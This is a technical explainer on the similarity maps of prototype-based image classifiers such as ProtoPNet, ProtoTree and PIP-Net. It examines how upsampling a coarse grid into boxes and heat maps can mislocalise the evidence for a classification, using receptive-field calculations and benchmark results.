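# Spatial resolution and misleading localisation in the similarity maps of prototype-based image classifiers

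## How prototype networks compare parts of images

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. For a photograph of a woodpecker, the network may match the bird's head with the head of a known woodpecker and its wing with a known wing. It adds up the strengths of the matches and outputs the species with the highest total. It also displays each pair of matching regions side by side, so a person can see which comparisons led to the answer.

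*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design as ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Many later networks build on it. For *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) collected 53 papers from leading venues, 42 of them about images. In a prototype network, the comparison is itself a step of the classification, whereas most other explanations of image classifiers come from a separate method that estimates which pixels mattered to a finished network. This makes the design appealing, including in medicine, where researchers have applied it to chest X-rays and the diagnosis of dementia.

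The regions a prototype network displays can be misleading. The network compares image parts on a coarse grid, often seven positions by seven, and the usual software enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph to draw a box or heat map. In a photograph of a bird, the box can land on a branch or the wrong part of the bird, while the score depends on other pixels.

### One photograph through ProtoPNet

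Chen and colleagues illustrate their network, ProtoPNet, with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, resized to 224×224 pixels. The photograph first passes through the backbone, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position and progressively make the grid coarser. They used standard backbones (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and added two layers that transform the vector at each grid position separately and set how many numbers it contains.

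The output is an H×W grid of D-dimensional vectors. Each position in the grid is called a cell. For the sparrow, H and W are both 7, and D is 128, 256 or 512, whichever works best in validation, so 49 cells represent the image's 50,176 pixels.

A prototype is also a vector of D numbers, which means that the network can measure its distance d from any cell: subtract the two vectors, square the differences and add them up to get d². ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class. With 200 bird species that makes 2,000 prototypes, and 98,000 distances for a single photograph. The network converts each distance into a similarity:

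s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive number ε keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. An exact match gives log(1/ε), the highest possible value. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. The formula gives near-perfect matches especially high scores. When d² is small but still well above ε, every tenfold drop in d² adds about 2.3 to the similarity.

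A prototype's similarity map consists of its similarities to all the cells. The invented example below uses a 3×3 grid instead of 7×7 and sets ε to 0.0001. Each entry shows the squared distance followed by the similarity.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.00 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.25 → 1.61 |
| Middle | 1.50 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 1.10 | 0.02 → 3.93 |
| Bottom | 3.00 → 0.29 | 2.00 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 0.69 |

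The network keeps only the maximum, 3.93, as the prototype's similarity score. The other eight cells have no effect on the decision, so the classifier would give the same answer if the 1.61 at the top right fell to zero or rose to 3.9.

For the real sparrow, a prototype from the head of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954, and its best match was in the upper right of the photograph. A prototype from the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31, respectively.

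The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every similarity score by a weight and adding up the results. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. If the two sparrow heads were the only prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23, and the Brewer's sparrow would get 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities.

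Training later readjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and classes other than its own towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to limit reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". The original penalty discourages negative weights but does not forbid them, so Elhadri and colleagues simplify when they describe the weights as strictly positive.

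### Projection onto training images

Training starts by adjusting the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. One favours having at least one cell in each training image close to a prototype of the image's own class, and the other favours keeping the image's cells far from the prototypes of other classes. The only labels are species names, with no information about where heads or wings are, so "head prototype" is a person's interpretation of what the network has learned.

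At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, with nothing to show a user. Projection links it to part of a training image. For a prototype p of class k, projection searches every cell of every training image of class k for the vector z closest to p, then replaces p with z. ProtoPNet repeats this at intervals during training. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, write the result as a tuple containing the training image, row, column and vector. When the finished network processes that training image, the prototype's distance from its own cell is zero, so its score is at its maximum, which is 9.21 when ε is 0.0001.

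Projection is why people say that prototypes correspond to real pieces of images. Chen and colleagues write that it lets them "conceptually equate each prototype with a training image patch". *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) calls projection arguably the most important stage of training, because without it, what a prototype means to a human is unclear.

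The procedure guarantees that the prototype is exactly the vector at one grid position of one training image. Linking that vector to a patch of pixels requires the further assumption that the vector in the top right cell, for example, describes the top right of the photograph.

Overwriting the prototypes could damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires a large lead, of at least 14 points of class score. In practice the damage seems negligible, at least in ProtoTree, a descendant of ProtoPNet. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) measured a mean accuracy of 82.19% before overwriting and 82.20% after it, across five training runs on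 bird photographs.

### ProtoTree and other variants

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a soft decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the similarity score sets how much of the image's weight goes right rather than left. The prediction averages the class distributions stored in the leaves. All classes share the prototypes, so a tree for 200 bird species needs only about 200 of them.

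ProtoTree uses an exponential because a share of weight has to lie between 0 and 1, which ProtoPNet's logarithm does not ensure. Xu-Darme and colleagues give ProtoTree's similarity as exp(−d²), while the original paper by Nauta and colleagues has exp(−d). With the square, the best cell in the example grid gets 0.98 and the cell above it gets 0.78. Without the square, they get 0.87 and 0.61. This difference affects how sharply the tree routes an image. Both exponentials and ProtoPNet's logarithm always decrease as distance grows, so all three formulas pick the same cell for a given set of vectors.

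Other networks compare the angle between the two vectors instead of this kind of distance. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that this change makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to training settings. The best-matching cell can differ between the two measures. But the network still compares prototypes with the cells of a coarse grid, so it is still difficult to relate a cell to pixels.

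### The birds and the cars

Most of the evidence on these networks comes from two photograph datasets, CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. Both pose fine-grained tasks, in which the classes look broadly alike and differ in details such as a wing bar or the shape of a headlight, so comparing parts ought to help.

CUB is the more useful of the two for studying location because of its annotations. Each photograph has a bounding box around the bird and a segmentation, which marks the bird's pixels. Annotators also marked 15 body parts, including the beak, crown, belly and tail. Researchers can use the segmentation to measure object overlap, which is the share of a highlighted region that lies on the bird. They can also use the part labels to check whether a supposed beak prototype consistently matches beaks.

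On CUB photographs cropped to the bounding box, ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% accuracy depending on the backbone, never more than 3.5 percentage points below the same backbone without prototypes. On full photographs, the three networks that Chen and colleagues trained scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. ProtoTree reached 82.2% on uncropped test photographs, although its training images included crops. Cropping also affects localisation, because a tightly cropped photograph has less background for a highlighted region to fall on.

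### Two claims in "this looks like that"

Chen and colleagues present "this looks like that" as a form of interpretability that matches how people describe their own thinking. Someone explaining why a bird is a clay-colored sparrow might point to its head and wing bars and say that they look like those of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Chen and colleagues distinguish ProtoPNet from methods that explain a classification after the fact, writing that "the explanations generated by our network are actually used during classification".

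An explanation from ProtoPNet consists of numbers and pictures. Of these, the numbers, which are similarity scores, enter the decision by construction. In another of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head prototype scores 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. These scores are terms of the sum that decides the species, and at a weight of 1 they add 10.891 to the woodpecker's class score. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) examined the network against formal requirements for explanations and agreed that its last step is sound. Their one reservation is that the logarithm makes the class score a non-linear function of the distances, so they remove the logarithm.

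The second claim is that the region marked on the photograph is where the score came from. Chen and colleagues describe the boxed region as "the image patch that the network considers to look like the corresponding prototype". The classification does not depend on this claim being true, because the software draws the box from an existing similarity map and never uses the box to compute a class score. Carmichael and colleagues accordingly count the localisation of parts and the heat maps among the features that do not follow from the form of the model. The dispute over misleading localisation concerns only this second claim. It is about faithfulness, the degree to which a highlighted region contains the pixels that the score depends on.

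Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024), in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*, identify two assumptions behind current prototype networks: that vectors close together come from image parts that look alike, and that each vector has a simple mapping to a local region of the image. The first can fail even when the second holds, so a box may mark exactly the right pixels and a person may still see no resemblance between them and the prototype.

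Carmichael and colleagues describe a simple way to break the second assumption without changing the network's decision. Suppose an extra layer swapped the rows and columns of the 7×7 grid just before the comparison with the prototypes. The grid would contain the same 49 vectors, so every maximum, every class score and the final answer would stay the same, but the highlighted region would move. The match for the sparrow's head, in the upper right of the photograph, would appear in the lower left, so the network could classify the bird correctly and still draw the box in the wrong place.

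## How a similarity map becomes a highlighted region

The software that draws a highlighted region overlays the similarity map on the image as if each cell corresponded to the same relative position in the image. For a 7×7 map and a 224×224 image, it multiplies each cell's row and column by 32, which puts the centres of neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. It does this for every backbone, even one that rearranged its grid cells.

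### From 49 scores to a rectangle

The default procedure comes from ProtoPNet and has three steps:

1. Enlarge the similarity map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with a smooth surface.
2. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and keep only the pixels at or above it.
3. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that encloses all of these pixels.

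The same procedure produces the picture of the prototype from its training image and the picture of the match from a new photograph, so a flaw in it can affect both halves of a "this looks like that" explanation.

Chen and colleagues reason that the patch corresponding to a prototype should be the one that activates it most strongly. This is a good reason to look for the peak of the map, but it doesn't establish that a peak in the top right of the grid belongs to the top right of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues found no justification for that assumption in the original paper, and they say that most of the papers extending ProtoPNet do not discuss the step from grid to photograph.

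The percentile cut always keeps the same number of pixels. The top 5% of the image's 50,176 pixels is about 2,509. One cell's share of the image is 32×32, or 1,024 pixels, so the cut keeps an area equal to 2.45 cells. A square that contains these pixels measures at least 50×50 pixels, although the similarity score came from a single cell.

The procedure keeps the same number of pixels however good the match is. It keeps 2,509 pixels for the clay-colored sparrow's strong match with its own species' head prototype, and just as many for its weak match with the Brewer's sparrow head prototype. A user has to read the scores to tell the two matches apart.

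The rectangle encloses all the surviving pixels, however scattered they are. Chen and colleagues define it that way, and so does the cropping function in *helpers.py*, from the code of ProtoVAE, a later prototype network. The function finds the first row with a surviving pixel from the top and from the bottom, and the first such column from the left and from the right, then returns these four limits. It does not separate clusters of pixels from one another.

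Many later networks use the same procedure. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) lists ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet as models that inherited ProtoPNet's code, including the upsampling.

The settings vary between papers, however. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) uses bilinear interpolation and keeps pixels above the 90th percentile. It attributes that threshold to ProtoPNet, but the ProtoPNet paper gives the 95th. The lower threshold doubles the number of highlighted pixels to about 5,018, or 4.9 cells, and the smallest square that can contain them grows to 71×71 pixels. Two papers can therefore describe ProtoPNet's highlighted region and mean areas that differ by a factor of two.

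### A box around two peaks

The rectangle works acceptably when the map has one compact peak. Suppose instead that a prototype of a bird's head scores 3.9 at row 2, column 2, where the head is, and 3.8 at row 6, column 6, where there is a branch. It scores 0.5 in every other cell.

The two peaks are four cells, or 128 pixels, apart in each direction. Both survive the cut, so the rectangle must contain both and covers at least 128×128 pixels, about a third of the image. The rectangle is larger than this because each peak has some width. If the 2,509 surviving pixels form two roughly round patches of similar size, each patch has a radius of about 20 pixels and the rectangle measures about 168×168 pixels, or 56% of the image. Fewer than one in ten of the pixels inside that rectangle are above the cut, and the cell at its centre scored 0.5, as low as any in the map.

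Only the maximum similarity affects the class scores, so lowering the branch's score to 0.5 would leave them all unchanged but shrink the box to a little over 50 pixels on a side. The box's size and position therefore depend partly on cells that don't affect the decision.

Carmichael and colleagues warn that the box can land on wildly inaccurate parts of the image when several of the top values are close, but this can also happen when they are not. If the software enlarged each cell into a plain 32×32 block, the surviving pixels would always include the three highest cells, no matter how far apart they lay or how much they differed. With bicubic interpolation, the slopes around the main peak also take up some of the 2,509 places, so a distant cell may be left out. But in a map as flat as this one, a branch that scored only 1.2 would still get a few pixels above the cut, which is enough to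 stretch the box. Real maps are less flat, so a stray peak will usually need a higher score to have this effect.

Near ties are probably less of a problem in the picture of the prototype. After projection, the prototype matches its own cell exactly, and few other cells are likely to come close. In a new photograph, no cell matches exactly, so several mediocre matches can have similar scores.

### Keeping only the best cell

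ProtoTree's software avoids the problem of two peaks. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, it sets every cell except the maximum to zero before it enlarges the map. In the example, the 3.8 on the branch becomes 0, and only the head is highlighted. Nauta and colleagues describe bicubic upsampling followed by a rectangular patch at the location of the nearest cell, but they do not mention the zeroing in their paper.

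PIP-Net, a later prototype network, shows a patch of fixed size instead of using an enlarged map. The patch measures 32×32 pixels (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*), the area one cell covers when a 7×7 grid lies over a 224×224 image. The supplement describes the size of the displayed region as a design choice, with PIP-Net and ProtoTree showing a single cell and ProtoPNet showing a larger area with all the cells that resemble the prototype.

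Highlighting only the most similar cell better shows where the score came from, since the classifier uses only the maximum. Highlighting all the similar cells can help a user work out what the prototype represents, by showing whether it responds to one thing or to many. ProtoPNet's rectangle does not serve either purpose well, because it combines the most similar cell with the other similar cells and does not distinguish between them.

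Zeroing the other cells determines which cell the software displays, but not which pixels that cell depends on. Nauta and colleagues call the visualised tree a faithful explanation of the model because the tree routes images using the same vector that the picture represents. The tree does use that vector, but the picture still relies on the assumption that the cell's location shows which pixels the vector depends on.

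### Smoothness without information

Interpolation turns the 49 similarity scores into 50,176 pixel values. Bicubic interpolation computes each pixel's value as a weighted sum of the 16 nearest cells, and bilinear interpolation uses a weighted average of the nearest four. The weights depend only on where the pixel lies between the cells, not on the photograph's colours or edges, so two photographs with the same 49 scores get identical heat maps even if they show different objects.

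In the example, the head scored 3.9 and the cell to its right scored 0.5. Halfway between their centres, bilinear interpolation gives 2.2. On a heat map this might appear as a patch of yellow on the bird's neck, which a user could easily read as moderate evidence from the neck. But the 2.2 is only an average of the two cells' scores. The network has one vector for each cell and never compared the prototype with anything at that point.

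Bicubic interpolation can also move the brightest spot on the heat map. If two neighbouring cells each score 1 and all the others score 0, the interpolated score halfway between them is 1.1 to 1.2, depending on the variant of the formula, so the brightest spot falls on the border between the two cells.

A plain 7×7 mosaic would show the same scores and make their coarseness visible. Carmichael and colleagues object that bicubic interpolation artificially raises the resolution of the map and leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated a contribution for each pixel. The mistake is understandable because some other methods do produce such estimates. An attribution map, which a separate algorithm computes by working backwards through the network, often appears as the same kind of coloured overlay. A user cannot tell from the colours whether the picture is based on 50,176 estimates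 or 49.

### Boxes, crops, heat maps and outlines

Users can see the enlarged map in several forms. For their red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a heat map over the whole photograph beside the same photograph with a box around the best match. ProtoTree's diagrams use crops, which contain the same pixels as a box but remove the surroundings. From a crop alone, a user cannot tell whether the part is at the edge of the bird or whether a similar part lies just outside the crop. Nauta and colleagues print the full training image next to each crop, which restores the context for the prototype.

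A heat map shows separate peaks as separate. In the branch example, it would have two bright spots with a dark area between them, whereas a box or crop would show everything from the head to the branch as one region. However, the colours cover the photograph and make the map look more precise than the grid is.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, compared six prototype networks and one other method by asking paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge prototypes. The photographs showed cars, birds, and cats, dogs and their relatives. Before the study, they had to choose how to display the prototypes. They rejected heat maps because these tended to hide much of the image. They also rejected rectangles as "quite misleading" because a rectangle could cover more than the activated area, and they criticised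 an earlier user study, HIVE, for relying on them.

In one of their examples, the heat map highlights irrelevant background, but the rectangle around it includes part of the foreground. Someone who saw only the rectangle would judge the prototype too favourably.

Their alternative is an outline around the area where the activation is above 70%, presumably of the map's highest value. The outline follows the shape of the activated area, can split into several pieces and leaves the photograph visible. Unlike a percentile cut, it depends on how high the peaks are. In the example, 70% of 3.9 is 2.73, so the branch would get its own outline if its activation were 3.8 but not if it were 1.2. The outline still comes from the enlarged map, so it makes the same assumption about location as the box it replaces.

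The choice of display matters in this study because Davoodi and colleagues told participants that a good patch contains relevant and identifying parts of the subject "and only such regions/parts". A rectangle that extends beyond the activated area could fail that test even if the area itself passed. With outlines, participants accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 89.6% of ProtoTree's and 95.2% of TesNet's. They were much less convinced by the matches, judging the marked region in a new image to be conceptually close to the prototype in 40.4% of cases for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for TesNet, the highest of the methods. The study did not show the same prototypes with rectangles, so the effect of the outlines on these judgements is unknown.

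### FunnyBirds scores with boxes and with similarity maps

Researchers can use FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, to directly compare ways of displaying a similarity map. Its 50 classes combine 26 variants of five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the images are synthetic, researchers can render the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls, and check whether the beak's importance in an explanation corresponds to that fall.

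To score an explanation, the benchmark converts it into one importance value per part. For ProtoPNet, the benchmark's creators filled the box of each of the class's prototypes with the prototype's similarity score multiplied by its weight, added up the filled boxes, and summed the values over the pixels of each part. They did not use boxes for other methods. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, considered this difference unfair and replaced each filled box with the prototype's enlarged similarity map, also multiplied by its weight. In one of their examples, a box covers almost the whole bird and gives the eyes an importance of 333, when the value should have been 0.

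They obtained these scores for the same ProtoPNet with both displays. Higher is better, and 1 is the maximum.

| Metric | What it checks | Boxes | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | Whether the importance of the parts matches the loss in class score when each is removed | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | Whether the explanation changes appropriately with the class | 0.56 | 0.64 |
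| Distractibility | Whether it leaves out parts that have no effect | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Controlled synthetic data check | Whether the selected parts suffice to identify the class | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | Whether the prediction survives when only the selected parts remain | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | Whether the prediction changes when the selected parts are gone | 0.93 | 0.89 |

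The single deletion score is a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect ordering of the parts. Undoing the rescaling gives an average correlation of 0.50 for boxes and 0.66 for similarity maps. This improvement required no change to the network.

Opłatek and colleagues originally reported a far larger improvement, from 0.24 to 0.73. They later found that the 0.24 came from an error in the benchmark's published code, and correcting it raised the score for boxes to 0.75. Most of the apparent advantage of similarity maps was therefore due to the error. They maintain that their conclusions hold. The direction of the effect does hold, but its size is much smaller than the paper's main results suggest.

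Similarity maps did worse than boxes on the last three metrics in the table. Opłatek and colleagues regard the higher scores for boxes as an artefact, because a box that covers nearly the whole bird selects nearly every part, so it is bound to include the ones that matter. This is plausible and fits the small gain in distractibility, which penalises superfluous parts. But the team also changed the rule for selecting parts. With boxes, a part counts if enough of its area lies inside them, and with similarity maps, if it holds a large enough share of the map's total. Some of the decline may come from the new rule.

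The choice of backbone made more difference than the choice of display. In the original experiments, Opłatek and colleagues trained their own networks and used similarity maps throughout. Single deletion was 0.73 with ResNet50, 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169. The last two values correspond to correlations just below zero, so these maps ordered the parts no better than chance, even though both networks classified the birds more accurately than the one with ResNet50. VGG19 had the best target sensitivity, at 0.80 against 0.50 for ResNet50. Opłatek and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of ResNet50 and to the receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect a cell, which is smaller in VGG19. They did not test this explanation, and a smaller receptive field should have made VGG19's maps easier to localise.

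## Which pixels one cell of the similarity map depends on

A highlighted region shows where a score came from only if three premises hold:

1. A cell's position in the grid matches a position in the photograph, so that the top right cell describes the top right of the photograph.
2. The cell's vector depends mainly on pixels near that position.
3. The top few per cent of the enlarged similarity map are those pixels.

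Papers on prototype networks often assume that each location in the backbone's output grid corresponds to a region of the image. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, builds on the principle that "a CNN's latent map preserves spatial information". The CNN is the convolutional backbone, and the latent map is the grid of vectors it outputs. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which extends PIP-Net, treats each grid location as a small region of the original image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), however, considers this reliance on preserved spatial information a key disadvantage of upsampling.

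Much of the question comes down to arithmetic on the sizes of the backbone's filters.

### Cell spacing and receptive field

Cell spacing is the distance, in input pixels, between the centres of neighbouring cells, which is 32 for the usual 7×7 grid. The area a cell describes is its receptive field, the set of all input pixels that can affect it. This area can be much wider than the cell spacing, so neighbouring fields can overlap heavily.

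Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive formulas for both quantities. Let k be the width of a layer's filter and s its stride, which is how many positions the filter moves between one output and the next. Let r be the width of the receptive field and j the cell spacing. In a network with a single path from input to output, each layer l changes them as follows:

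r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

The width of the receptive field and the spacing j between neighbouring cells, both measured in input pixels, start at 1 because each input pixel depends only on itself and is one pixel from the next. A filter of width 3 takes in one extra cell on each side. Each of those cells is j pixels further out, so the field grows by 2j.

VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and stride 1. These layers form five blocks, each ending in a pooling layer with stride 2 that keeps the highest value in every 2×2 square.

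| After | Grid | Cell spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions | 224×224 | 1 | 5 |
| First pooling | 112×112 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions | 112×112 | 2 | 14 |
| Second pooling | 56×56 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 56×56 | 4 | 40 |
| Third pooling | 28×28 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 convolutions | 28×28 | 8 | 92 |
| Fourth pooling | 14×14 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 convolutions | 14×14 | 16 | 196 |
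| Fifth pooling | 7×7 | 32 | 212 |

The final cells are 32 pixels apart, but each depends on a square 212 pixels wide. Most of that width comes from the late layers. The last three convolutions add 96 pixels, while the first two add 4. All five use filters of the same width, but the last three add more because each step across their grid covers 16 pixels of the photograph.

The two layers that ProtoPNet adds to its backbone have filters of width 1, so they do not enlarge a cell's receptive field. Each prototype is also compared with one cell at a time. Changing pixels outside the best-matching cell's receptive field therefore cannot affect how well that cell matches, though it can make another cell match better.

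### Clipping at the edges of the photograph

A field 212 pixels wide does not fit inside a 224-pixel photograph unless it is almost exactly in the middle. The rest hangs over the edge, where the network fills in zeros that carry no information about the picture. According to Araujo and colleagues, the field of VGG16's first cell starts 90 pixels before the edge. Each later cell's field starts 32 pixels further on. Numbering the pixels from 0 to 223, the seven columns of the grid have these fields:

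| Column of the grid | Receptive field | Part inside the photograph | Width inside (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −90 to 121 | 0 to 121 | 122 |
| 2 | −58 to 153 | 0 to 153 | 154 |
| 3 | −26 to 185 | 0 to 185 | 186 |
| 4 | 6 to 217 | 6 to 217 | 212 |
| 5 | 38 to 249 | 38 to 223 | 186 |
| 6 | 70 to 281 | 70 to 223 | 154 |
| 7 | 102 to 313 | 102 to 223 | 122 |

The rows work the same way, so squaring the average width of 162.3 pixels gives an average area of about 26,337 pixels, or 52.5% of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues report the same percentage and call it the mean receptive field. A corner cell can depend on 30% of the photograph, and the central cell on 90%.

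Deeper backbones than VGG16 have larger receptive fields. VGG19, which has three more convolutional layers, has a mean receptive field of 70.4% of the image. ResNet50's field is 483 pixels wide, so even its corner cells cover the whole image, and ResNet152's is 1,507 pixels wide. Carmichael and colleagues find that most backbones in earlier prototype networks have a mean receptive field of 100%, so each cell depends on every pixel.

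The designers of these backbones had no reason to keep the receptive fields small. Araujo and colleagues compared a range of networks and found that ImageNet accuracy tended to rise roughly logarithmically with receptive field size. They conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for recognising objects, since the networks also differ in depth, width and other respects.

### Grid position and image position

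The same formulas give the centre of each receptive field, which shows whether the software places each cell correctly. For VGG16, the centres are at 15.5, 47.5, 79.5 and so on. These are exactly the centres of the 32-pixel blocks that the software assigns to the cells, so multiplying by 32 is correct for this backbone.

According to Araujo and colleagues' figures, the receptive fields of ResNet50's cells are centred at pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on. The software therefore draws each cell about 14 pixels too far down and to the right, which is a little under half a cell. Clipping causes a larger discrepancy at the edges of the image. For a corner cell in VGG16, the visible part of the receptive field is centred 60.5 pixels from the two nearest edges, but the software centres the cell 15.5 pixels from them.

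ResNets and many other networks have several paths from input to output, and the paths to a single output can be centred on different inputs. Araujo and colleagues give a toy example with two paths, only one of which pads its input. The offset between the two centres changes from one output to the next, so one output depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five. They call a network aligned if, for every output, all paths have the same centre.

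In Carmichael and colleagues' counterexample, the network swaps the rows and columns of its grid before the comparison, so a cell of the similarity map can depend on none of the pixels the software assigns to it. Suppose that VGG16's best match for a head prototype is the vector in row 2, column 6, which depends on pixel rows 0 to 153 and pixel columns 70 to 223. The swap moves this vector to row 6, column 2, and the software assigns it the block at pixel rows 160 to 191 and columns 32 to 63. That block lies entirely outside the vector's receptive field, so painting it black would not change the vector used to compute the score.

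The counterexample does not explain what goes wrong in ProtoPNet, because ordinary backbones do not transpose their grids. Carmichael and colleagues nonetheless call the assumption that the grid lines up with the photograph "dubious", which seems too strong for VGG16, where the centres line up to the pixel.

Their own method avoids the assumption. It gives every input pixel its own coordinates, then goes through the network's operations in order and records which coordinates feed into each output. If a layer moves a vector, the record moves with it, so the method would find the right region even in the transposed network. However, it returns the receptive field, which for most backbones is the entire photograph.

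### Finer grids

If 49 cells are too few, an obvious remedy is to use more of them. But the number of cells and the size of their receptive fields can vary separately. VGG16 has a 14×14 grid at two different depths:

| Where the grid comes from | Grid | Receptive field (pixels wide) | Mean receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fourth pooling layer | 14×14 | 100 | 15.7% |
| After the last convolution | 14×14 | 196 | 46.7% |
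| After the fifth pooling layer | 7×7 | 212 | 52.5% |

A cell from the deeper of the two 14×14 grids can depend, on average, on three times as much of the photograph as a cell from the shallower one, although similarity maps from the two grids would look equally detailed. Dropping only the last pooling layer quadruples the number of cells but reduces the mean receptive field by less than six percentage points. ProtoPNet's highlighted region also stays the same size, because the percentile cut still keeps 2,509 pixels.

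Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Common?*, tried a finer grid on HPnet, a hierarchical version of ProtoPNet that learns separate prototypes for each branching point in a tree of classes. They used the evolutionary tree of 190 bird species and photographs of those species from CUB with the backgrounds removed. They increased the grid from 7×7 to 28×28 by removing the pooling layers near the end of the backbone.

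The prototypes were judged by part purity, which measures whether a prototype keeps landing on the same body part. For each species below a branching point, the ten photographs that matched the prototype best were selected, and a 32×32 window was centred on the best match in each. Each of CUB's 15 labelled parts was then counted by how often it fell inside the window. A part's score is its frequency in the species where it appeared least often, and the prototype's purity is the score of its best part. A prototype that always landed on the crown would have a purity of 1.

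| HPnet grid | Part purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.14 | 36.18% |
| 28×28 | 0.14 | 20.68% |

The finer grid did not change purity and reduced accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. Manogaran and colleagues also show examples in which the 28×28 map highlights a small, well-defined spot, but the spot falls on different parts of the bird in different photographs. Users would probably find such a map more convincing than a coarse one, although they would have no better reason to trust it.

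This is one experiment on a network that was already classifying badly, so it gives little evidence of how much accuracy a better network would lose. Modifying the network may itself have caused part of the loss. If the late filters started from ImageNet weights, as ProtoPNet's do, they had learned to combine cells that were farther apart than the ones they received after the modification.

PIP-Net also uses a finer grid, with much better results. Nauta and colleagues took standard backbones already trained on other images and changed the stride of the last layers from 2 to 1, so the filters move one position at a time instead of two. This enlarges the grid from 7×7 to 28×28 for ResNet50 and to 26×26 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional network. The smaller strides also narrow the receptive field, because the late filters span fewer pixels. For ResNet50 the recursion gives a field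 of about 240 pixels, half the original 483 but still wider than the photograph. The cells are now 8 pixels apart.

PIP-Net combines the finer grid with a different way of training. It has no separate prototype vectors. Each number in a cell's vector stands for one prototype, and a softmax makes the numbers add up to 1, so they act as the probabilities that the cell shows each prototype. During training the network receives two altered versions of the same image, and an alignment loss compares the vectors z′ and z″ at each position:

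loss = −log(z′ · z″), averaged over all cells

With two prototypes, the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a dot product of 0.18 and a loss of 1.71. The loss reaches zero only when the network assigns the cell to the same single prototype with certainty in both versions of the image. Another loss term prevents the network from using one prototype for everything.

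On CUB's test photographs, PIP-Net's prototypes had a mean purity of 0.93 with ConvNeXt-tiny and 0.65 with ResNet50, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet with a ResNet. These values are not comparable with HPnet's 0.14, because the ten best matches for PIP-Net and ProtoPNet come from the whole dataset, not from each species. The grid cannot explain the gap between PIP-Net's two values, because the ResNet50 version has a slightly finer grid. Nauta and colleagues suspect that ConvNeXt benefits from a first layer that cuts the image into separate patches, and that the last layers of a ResNet retain location poorly.

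The training seems to matter more than the grid. HComP-Net, which Manogaran and colleagues propose as an improvement on HPnet, uses PIP-Net's alignment loss and 26×26 grid. When they removed the loss terms taken from PIP-Net but kept the grid, purity fell from 0.72 to 0.53, while accuracy rose from 70.01% to 81.62%.

Purity measures where the window lands, so even a purity of 0.93 does not show which pixels the score depends on. A cell that always peaked over the head but used the colour of the whole bird would still have perfect purity. The alignment loss does not prevent this, since both versions of the image contain the whole bird.

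### The effective receptive field

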